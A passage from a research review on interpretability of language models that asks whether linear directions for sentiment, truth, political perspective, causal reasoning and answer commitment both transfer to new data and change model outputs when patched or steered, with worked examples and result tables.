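A charge direction could also explain the curve that Lyngbaek and colleagues found in their sentence embeddings. Positive and negative sentences both carry charge and neutral ones carry little, so the neutral average should lie to one side of the line between the other two. The researchers isolated this sideways dimension by taking the difference between the negative and neutral averages and removing the part along the sentiment direction, but they did not identify what it measures. This dimension could also reflect subject matter, if neutral sentences tend to cover different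 topics.

### Mixed reviews and reviews of several things

Psychologists met the problem of the first three rows long ago. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) describes it as Kaplan's ambivalence-indifference problem: a net score can't distinguish weak feelings on both sides from strong, conflicting ones. Psychometric models therefore measure P and N separately. One index of ambivalence is

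(P + N)/2 − |P − N|,

which is 0 for the factual notice, 1 for the mildly mixed review, 4 for the strongly mixed one and −2 for the two one-sided reviews. It can be computed from total charge and net sentiment together but not from net sentiment alone.

Tigges and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both scored answers as positive or negative, so a mixed review had no correct answer of its own. This is a limit of the measurement, and it does not show how language models represent mixed feelings. It would be more informative to read the charge direction on reviews that people had rated separately for praise and criticism.

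Some mixed texts are easier because their positive and negative parts concern different things. *Incorporating Dynamic Semantics into Pre-Trained Language Model for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) reports that at least 10.2% of the reviews in its data discuss several aspects of a product. One sentence about computer memory is positive about DDR5 but negative about DDR3 and the system memory, so no single score can correctly describe its sentiment toward all three.

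A transformer keeps a vector for every token, though, so the value along one direction can vary within a sentence, as it may have done at the two characters' commas in the mood stories. Separate values could also represent the sentiment about DDR5 and DDR3. But a token that summarises the whole review, such as the last one, has only one value along the direction, which can only give the overall balance of positive and negative sentiment. Probes that use just the last token, or the average of all tokens, are therefore most likely to miss this kind of mixed sentiment.

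### Sarcasm

Sarcasm combines positive words with a negative meaning. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which describes a system that controls a robot's face from a language model's activations, tests this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 200 sets of three short texts. In the sarcastic text, a positive remark follows bad news. In the sincere text, the same remark follows good news. In the third text, a literally negative remark follows the bad news.

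Projected valence at the most important positive word, such as "well", was 0.22 lower on average in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one. The word and the sentence around it were the same in both, so the difference must come from context outside the sentence. The values at negated words in GPT-2 small also depend on context.

The drop in valence at the sarcastic remark could come from the bad news before it rather than from the model recognising sarcasm. The remark always follows bad news, and a left-to-right model can carry negative sentiment from that news to any later word. Measuring valence at a sincere remark after bad news, such as thanks to a helpful nurse, would help distinguish the two explanations. If valence fell just as much there, the bad news alone could explain the drop.

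One number could not express everything about the remark, even if the model understood it perfectly. "Well done" after a disaster expresses the same negative judgment as a plain complaint, but a reader also notices that the words are positive. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector that scores a remark's literal polarity from −1 to 1 and separately estimates what one would expect from the situation and how far the two disagree. This separation is a design choice, not a finding about activations. A language model might represent literal and intended sentiment along the same direction but at different layers or tokens.

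### Degrees of sentiment

A sentiment direction has a continuous scale, but a higher activation may not mean stronger approval. Lyngbaek and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 between projections and human ratings. A score that only sorted texts into an upper and a lower half, and ordered them at random within each half, would reach 0.75. The reported values are therefore compatible with a direction that separates good from bad fairly well but measures degree poorly. Computing the correlations separately for positive and negative sentences would test whether the direction also measures degree.

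Moderate activations in GPT-2 small are particularly hard to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found a wide neutral band in their web-text test where one might expect mild sentiment. They take this as a sign of superposition, in which a model stores more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A slightly positive value may then reflect mild approval or an unrelated property whose direction is not quite at right angles to sentiment.

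Strength of feeling can also mean arousal, which a valence scale cannot capture. Lyngbaek and colleagues give the example of "ecstatic" and "serene", which are both positive but differ in arousal. They fitted a separate direction for arousal. On sentences not used in the fitting, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.65 for Facebook posts but only 0.36 for EmoBank, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for the valence direction. The human raters agreed much less about arousal in EmoBank than on Facebook (0.25 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), so noisy ratings may explain much of the gap. However, raters also disagreed considerably about valence in EmoBank (0.34), and the valence direction still did well there.

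## Whether transfer and causal evidence agree for other concepts

The sentiment direction classifies the sentiment of unrelated text fairly well, and patching it changes the model's predictions. These two kinds of evidence need not agree for other concepts, and few researchers have collected both for the same direction. Truth has been studied the longest, and its directions have been harder to transfer than those for sentiment.

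### Truth and negation

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. It also used negated statements and pairs joined by "and" or "or".

In such data, truth can be hard to separate from how likely the wording is. The correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement was 0.85 for plain statements about cities. It was −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A direction that tracked only likelihood would therefore label most negated statements wrongly.

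Marks and Tegmark decided where to fit their directions by asking the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replacing one vector at a time with the vector from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacement affected the answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the place where the model answers. They fitted directions at the full stop, and noted the similarity to the summaries that Tigges and colleagues had found at punctuation.

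The main axis of the city statements also separated true from false in several other datasets. However, in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the direction for plain statements. The two directions were roughly at right angles in layer 12 and aligned only in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were also opposite in the 13B model, but the 70B model had a common direction for both.

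A model with two components can produce all three patterns. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the vector contains

τg + τπq,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a component that reverses under negation. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a component could represent close association, as between "Paris" and "France". The difference between true and false is then 2(g + q) for plain statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. If g and q are at right angles, the cosine between these differences is

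(|g|² − |q|²) / (|g|² + |q|²).

It is negative when q is longer than g, zero when they are equally long, and positive when g is longer. Fitting on both kinds of statement helps because adding the two differences cancels q.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both components at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the component that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. If these shares stand for |q|² and |g|², the formula gives a cosine of −0.58. At layer 12 both were about 33%, which gives a cosine of zero, and in the middle layers the general component became the larger of the two. Bürger and colleagues had concluded in 2024, from layer 12 alone, that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues regard this two-dimensional space as a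 transitional stage in the model's processing.

In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on plain statements ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones (AUROC near 0). The same kind of probe worked well on negations in the middle layers. Its accuracy on new plain statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so testing on more plain statements would not have revealed the problem.

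Training can also correct the sign. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with later versions trained to answer questions. It measures separation by d′, the distance between true and false statements relative to their spread, with a negative value when the order is wrong. Probes fitted on plain statements separated negated ones as follows:

| d′ on negated statements | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
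|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

For normally distributed values with equal spread, −1.28 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.18 and +3.05 to one of 0.98. Both base models also answered "False" to almost every negated statement. Their general truth direction seems to have reflected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The study did not test whether the answers varied with this direction from statement to statement.

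### Truth in other topics and formats

The disagreement over negation is partly about which models and layers to test. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth classifiers failed on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient criterion. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found strong transfer between logical forms of a statement but weaker transfer to the question collections MMLU and TriviaQA.

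Those collections differ from simple statements in several ways, including subject, ambiguity and difficulty. Poulis and colleagues therefore varied difficulty while keeping to facts about cities. One of their harder statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for counting and arithmetic. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the directions and could improve their transfer to factual statements.

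They also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes fitted on one task failed on others, while fitting on more than 40 datasets helped. One would expect both results if each dataset's direction combined a shared component with one specific to that dataset, since averaging across datasets would dilute the specific components.

### Which truth directions change the answer

Marks and Tegmark also intervened along their directions and made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They compared directions found by mean difference, logistic regression and an unsupervised method. All three methods distinguished true from false statements about equally well, but the mean-difference directions had the largest causal effect. For sentiment in Pythia-1.4b, by contrast, mean difference and logistic regression had similar effects.

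Their explanation is that logistic regression favors a direction with less interference from other features. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (0.6, 0.8). Truth contributes ±1 times its direction, and the other feature ±3 times its own.

| Statement | Vector | Value along (1, 0) | Value along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, feature +3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
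| True, feature −3 | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| False, feature +3 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| False, feature −3 | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The mean difference is (2, 0), which lies exactly along the truth direction, but a cut-off at zero on that axis mislabels two of the four statements. Logistic regression, fitted until it separates the classes as widely as possible, gives (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the other feature and labels all four correctly.

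The most accurate probe does not always have the largest effect when patched. The most accurate birth-year probe, for example, had no useful effect. Under the approximation used for sentiment patching, a patch's effect is how far it moves the vector times how strongly later layers respond to movement in that direction. If later layers respond only to movement along (1, 0), patching between a true and a false statement with the same feature value has an effect of 2 × 1 = 2 for mean difference and 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 for logistic regression. If they respond only to movement along (0.8, −0.6), both effects are 1.6. In this example, a larger effect for mean difference therefore suggests that later layers respond to truth along a direction close to the mean difference.

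For these factual statements, both transfer and causal evidence support a truth direction, as they do for sentiment. But this result depends heavily on the layer and the training data.

### Political perspective

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to write from the perspective of different US lawmakers. They fitted linear probes to the outputs of attention heads to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on voting records. The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers.

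The same probes also predicted existing measures of news outlets' political slant when the models imitated those outlets. Intervening on the heads made the generated text more liberal or conservative. Transfer and causal tests therefore both succeeded for a concept quite different from sentiment.

The names of well-known politicians and newspapers have political associations, so the probes may partly respond to the name in the prompt rather than the perspective the model adopts. Unattributed text, or invented politicians described only by their positions, would be a harder test of the probes. The intervention changed a set of heads, each with its own direction, so it does not show that one direction in the residual stream controls political stance.

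The liberal–conservative scale may be too simple. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate vector for each of several political dimensions, because a single axis can mix them. For example, a person might favour both higher taxes and stricter immigration rules. A single axis suits lawmakers better, since American party politics makes many opinions go together.

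### Cause and effect: a readable answer that the model does not give

Ding and Zhang (2026) report the clearest candidate for a direction that transfers but has no effect in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They used CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In 80 of its questions, the evidence contradicts common sense, such as a premise that smoking prevents lung cancer. They also made a version of every question with cause and effect swapped.

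They fitted a probe on questions that agree with common sense and applied it, unchanged, to questions that contradict it. Across the eight instruction-tuned models in their main comparison, the probe found the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time, and the gap persisted in larger models.

To test wider transfer, Ding and Zhang applied the CLadder probe to CounterBench, a benchmark whose questions use invented words for causes and effects. The table shows accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CLadder and on two groups of CounterBench questions.

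| Layer | CLadder (%) | CounterBench, adjacent (%) | CounterBench, transitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.8 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| 8 | 97.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 98.1 | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| 16 | 99.4 | 50.6 | 60.6 |
| 20 | 98.1 | 76.9 | 89.4 |
| 24 | 98.1 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| 28 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 85.0 |

Accuracy on CLadder is almost the same in all these layers, so it does not predict where the probe will transfer. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the CounterBench results, which makes its scores somewhat too high. But with 160 questions in each group, guessing would have a standard error of about 4 points, or 6 if the two versions of each question count as one. The probes at layers 20 to 28 all score well above chance, so the choice of layer cannot explain the transfer.

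The probes transferred less reliably between wordings. The researchers wrote the CLadder questions in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese one, and tested each version's probe on the other four. Accuracy ranged from 45.0% to 95.6% and averaged 67.2%. They ran this test at layer 16, where transfer to CounterBench had also failed, so accuracy might have been higher at a later layer.

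The causal evidence is more mixed than "readable but unused" implies. At layer 27, Ding and Zhang removed the main direction along which 30 pairs of exchanged questions differed. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities for the two versions of a question by 96.3%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction made almost no difference. The model's output appears to depend on the first direction, at least for ordinary questions.

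Part of that result may follow from the method. The direction is defined as the one along which paired questions differ most, so removing it makes their two vectors more alike, whatever the direction represents. Because layer 27 is close to the end of the network, this also tends to make the outputs more alike.

In another test, Ding and Zhang changed the value along the direction on the questions that contradict common sense. Accuracy moved by at most 2.5 points. With 80 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points, and they call this a null result of limited power. The new values were also a poor choice for reversing an answer. They were typical of questions that agree with common sense, except in one setting that went two standard deviations above the average for those questions. That average (26.25) was only about half a standard deviation from the average for questions that contradict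 common sense (24.09). Tigges and colleagues had exchanged values between texts with opposite labels, which is a much stronger test.

Replacing the whole vector at the last token with one from a matched ordinary question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. This is weak evidence about the direction, because any change that made the model ignore the question would correct about half of them, although the random replacements corrected fewer.

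The answer format also affects the score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when asked a plain yes-or-no question about cause, and 0.988 when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The model can therefore act on the information, but fails to when the question is asked in certain ways.

The study confirms that a probe can transfer while the model gives wrong answers, but it does not show that a direction can transfer without having a causal effect. The probe that transferred came from logistic regression at layer 24, whereas the interventions used another direction at layer 27, so the study did not test any single direction for both transfer and causal effect. Ding and Zhang concede that the labels in their main test are partly confounded with the form of the question, and they rely on further controls to argue that the probe detects more than wording.

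### Answer commitment: a small effect and a reading that fails on new prompts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, provide a candidate for the opposite case. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write four lines of working before giving its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

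where the probabilities are those of continuing with a complete positive or negative verdict. This score usually settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before the model wrote it. When the model was going to be wrong, δ settled on the wrong answer, so it measures the model's preference and not the truth.

The researchers then trained a linear readout to predict δ from the last token's vector at layer 21. In one variation, they changed the instructions and the labels on the five lines. In another, the model had to answer "affirmative" or "negative". The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

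| Readout trained on | Original prompt | New wording | New answer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same condition | 0.955 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| All three conditions | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| The other two conditions only | 0.770 | 0.444 | 0.728 |

Changing the wording but not the arithmetic cut the correlation from 0.950 to 0.444. The cut-off that complicated the adverb test in GPT-2 cannot explain this drop, because shifting or rescaling all the values together does not change a correlation. The reading still transferred partly, since 0.444 is well above zero and the other two changes lowered the correlation much less.

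Zhang and colleagues infer that the three conditions share information about the preference but encode it along different directions. The success of the readout trained on all three is weaker support for this than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a single readout can add together three unrelated directions, one for each prompt, provided they do not interfere. A different fitting method might also have found a more general direction. Zhang and colleagues used ridge regression, which can still favour components specific to the training prompts, and did not report a mean-difference direction for comparison.

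Steering had an equally modest effect. The researchers added the ridge direction to the last token's vector at layer 24 and recomputed δ.

| Strength | Average shift in δ | Shifted as intended | Preferred answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 60.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.058 | 67.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.115 | 68.0% | 1.6% |

Even the largest shift multiplies the odds of "yes" by only 1.12 and is less than a twentieth of the average distance from a tie (2.58). None of the model's generated answers changed. A stronger push might have had a larger effect, since the shift was still growing at strength 8, but the study provides no evidence of that.

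In a further experiment, steering individual attention heads from which δ was easiest to read moved δ by 0.026 on average, while steering randomly chosen heads at the same strength moved it by 0.070. The medians were almost equal, so a few large values may explain the gap, but the heads that were easiest to read were clearly not more influential than the random ones.

The causal effect in this study is slight and transfer is partial, so "causal effect without transfer" is too strong a label for it. The extra dimensions that DAS learned for sentiment are a better example, because they fitted the film template but worked less well on real reviews.

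### Concepts that need several directions

Two more studies from 2026 report both transfer and causal effects, but for sets of directions. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Their probe maps each object's vector into a smaller space, where the distance between two objects should show whether they are related and the direction from one to the other should show how.

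In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation with the true structure reached about 0.80 for whether objects were related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. An untrained network scored near zero, which answers a standard objection to probes. The probe also worked on new objects and new wordings, although less well, and adding two objects to a description more than halved some scores. Adding a relation's direction to an object's vector shifted the model's answers. The researchers compared adding the direction with subtracting it, which shows that the sign matters, but they would need to test random directions too to show that these directions are special.

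In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built four directions for kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, without labelled texts. For each of a set of words expressing doubt or certainty, they calculated which change to an intermediate vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word. They then subtracted the changes for certainty words from those for doubt words to get the directions. Adding these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, and a score based on them transferred between reasoning benchmarks more reliably than trained estimators did.

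Braun and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words that express doubt, so it is less surprising that adding them makes the model produce hesitant text than it would be for a mean-difference direction. The transfer result also doesn't come from the directions alone, because the score multiplies the reading from them by the average uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions.

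### Radwan's tests on categories

*Nine Emotion Centroids* describes seven tests in which Radwan's recipe for a valence axis failed on categorical concepts, such as kinds of object. In the largest, Radwan applied the recipe to 500 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and compared its directions with mean-difference directions fitted from labels. The recipe's average AUROC was 0.49, the same as for random directions. Tests on nine groups of objects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B gave AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.511 at five depths.

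These results are evidence against the recipe, but not against the existence of directions for categories. The recipe looks for the axis along which group averages vary most, which works for emotions because pleasant and unpleasant ones tend to lie at opposite ends. But if nine categories were all equally far from one another, for instance with averages at (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, the averages would vary equally in all eight dimensions they span, and the recipe would return an arbitrary axis. The difference between the first category's average and the mean of the others would still separate that category perfectly.

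Radwan's own comparisons support this reading. The AxBench test uses supervised directions as its standard, which presupposes that the concepts have such directions. In another test, the recipe scored 0.52 on five concepts at once, while supervised directions for the same concepts scored 0.78.

Other tests on the list are not failures in the same sense. Radwan found that the valence axis was nearly at right angles to the directions for about 100 categorical concepts, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038, which is desirable if valence is a separate property. A retrieval test scored 0.84 percentage points below a supervised baseline. This is a small loss, and it does not show how the method compares with chance.

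### The four combinations with real cases

With the evidence from other concepts, the table from the start of the report looks like this:

| | Intervening along it changes the output | Intervening along it has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **It transfers** | Sentiment; truth of simple facts, at suitable layers; political perspective, with many heads | No clean case; the cause-and-effect probe transfers, but the interventions used another direction |
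| **It does not transfer** | No clean case; answer preference transfers partly and has a slight effect | Least-squares probe for birth years in Llama-2-7B |

Clear examples are hardest to find for the two cells where transfer and causal evidence disagree. This shortage is poor evidence that the two usually agree, because researchers have more reason to run causal tests on directions that transfer, and rarely run careful interventions on directions that fail on new data. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, as with the weak push in the cause-and-effect study.

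### Why sentiment may be a favourable case

Sentiment directions are unusually easy to find and transfer. This could be because sentiment is frequent in training text, varies mainly along one dimension, is expressed by individual words, and helps to predict the next word. The other concepts allow only a rough comparison because they differ from sentiment in several of these ways at once.

The best-supported explanation is that individual words can convey sentiment but not truth. "Superb" is positive in nearly any sentence, so sentiment directions from different texts can draw on the same words. "France", however, completes a true statement about Paris and a false one about Tokyo, and adding "not" reverses both. The layers at which transfer succeeds fit this explanation. An early-layer sentiment direction already picked out emotional words in web text, while truth directions transferred to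 negations only from the middle layers and the cause-and-effect probe transferred only in late ones. Political perspective also transferred well, perhaps largely because of individual names.

Because vocabulary can explain some of the transfer for sentiment, wide transfer is weaker evidence of an abstract concept there than equally wide transfer would be for truth. Vocabulary can't explain all of the sentiment results, as the tests with negated words and the mood stories showed.

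A concept that can be expressed as one number does not necessarily have a single direction that transfers. Truth has two values but needed at least two directions in the early layers. The answer preference δ is a single number by definition, yet its readout transferred poorly to a new wording. Radwan's narrower result is that having one dominant axis helps a method that finds the direction of largest variation. Sentiment is not strictly one-dimensional either, because much of the difference between positive and negative texts lay outside one direction.

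**Predicting the next word.** The answer preference δ is also a problem for the simplest explanation based on usefulness for next-word prediction, because δ is directly useful for predicting "yes" or "no". Sentiment may differ because it affects the choice of adjectives, verbs and verdicts in many contexts, while δ matters for one word in one format. A model would then have more reason to encode sentiment in the same way everywhere. The fine-tuning results for truth are consistent with this. After training that presumably rewarded correct answers, the direction from plain statements also had the right sign for negated ones. But fine-tuning changes many things, and neither result isolates usefulness as the cause.

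None of these studies tested whether directions transfer better for concepts that appear more often in training text. Sentiment directions work in GPT-2 small, whereas some truth directions agreed only in a 70-billion-parameter model. Smaller models should be able to learn both frequent concepts and concepts expressed by single words, so this difference in model size fits either explanation. In OLMo-7B, the probe for relations improved throughout pretraining, which shows the benefit of more training in general, not of more examples of one concept.

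Sentiment also has advantages unrelated to language models, namely many labelled datasets on films, products, tweets and fiction, and two obvious answers to patch between. Researchers could test one set of directions for both transfer and causal effect, which the cause-and-effect study did not do. Formality and toxicity, which Radwan proposes as the next concepts for the recipe, share many of sentiment's advantages, including dependence on vocabulary. A concept that varies by degree but has no vocabulary of its own, such as how well evidence supports a conclusion, would be a harder test of the explanation about individual words.
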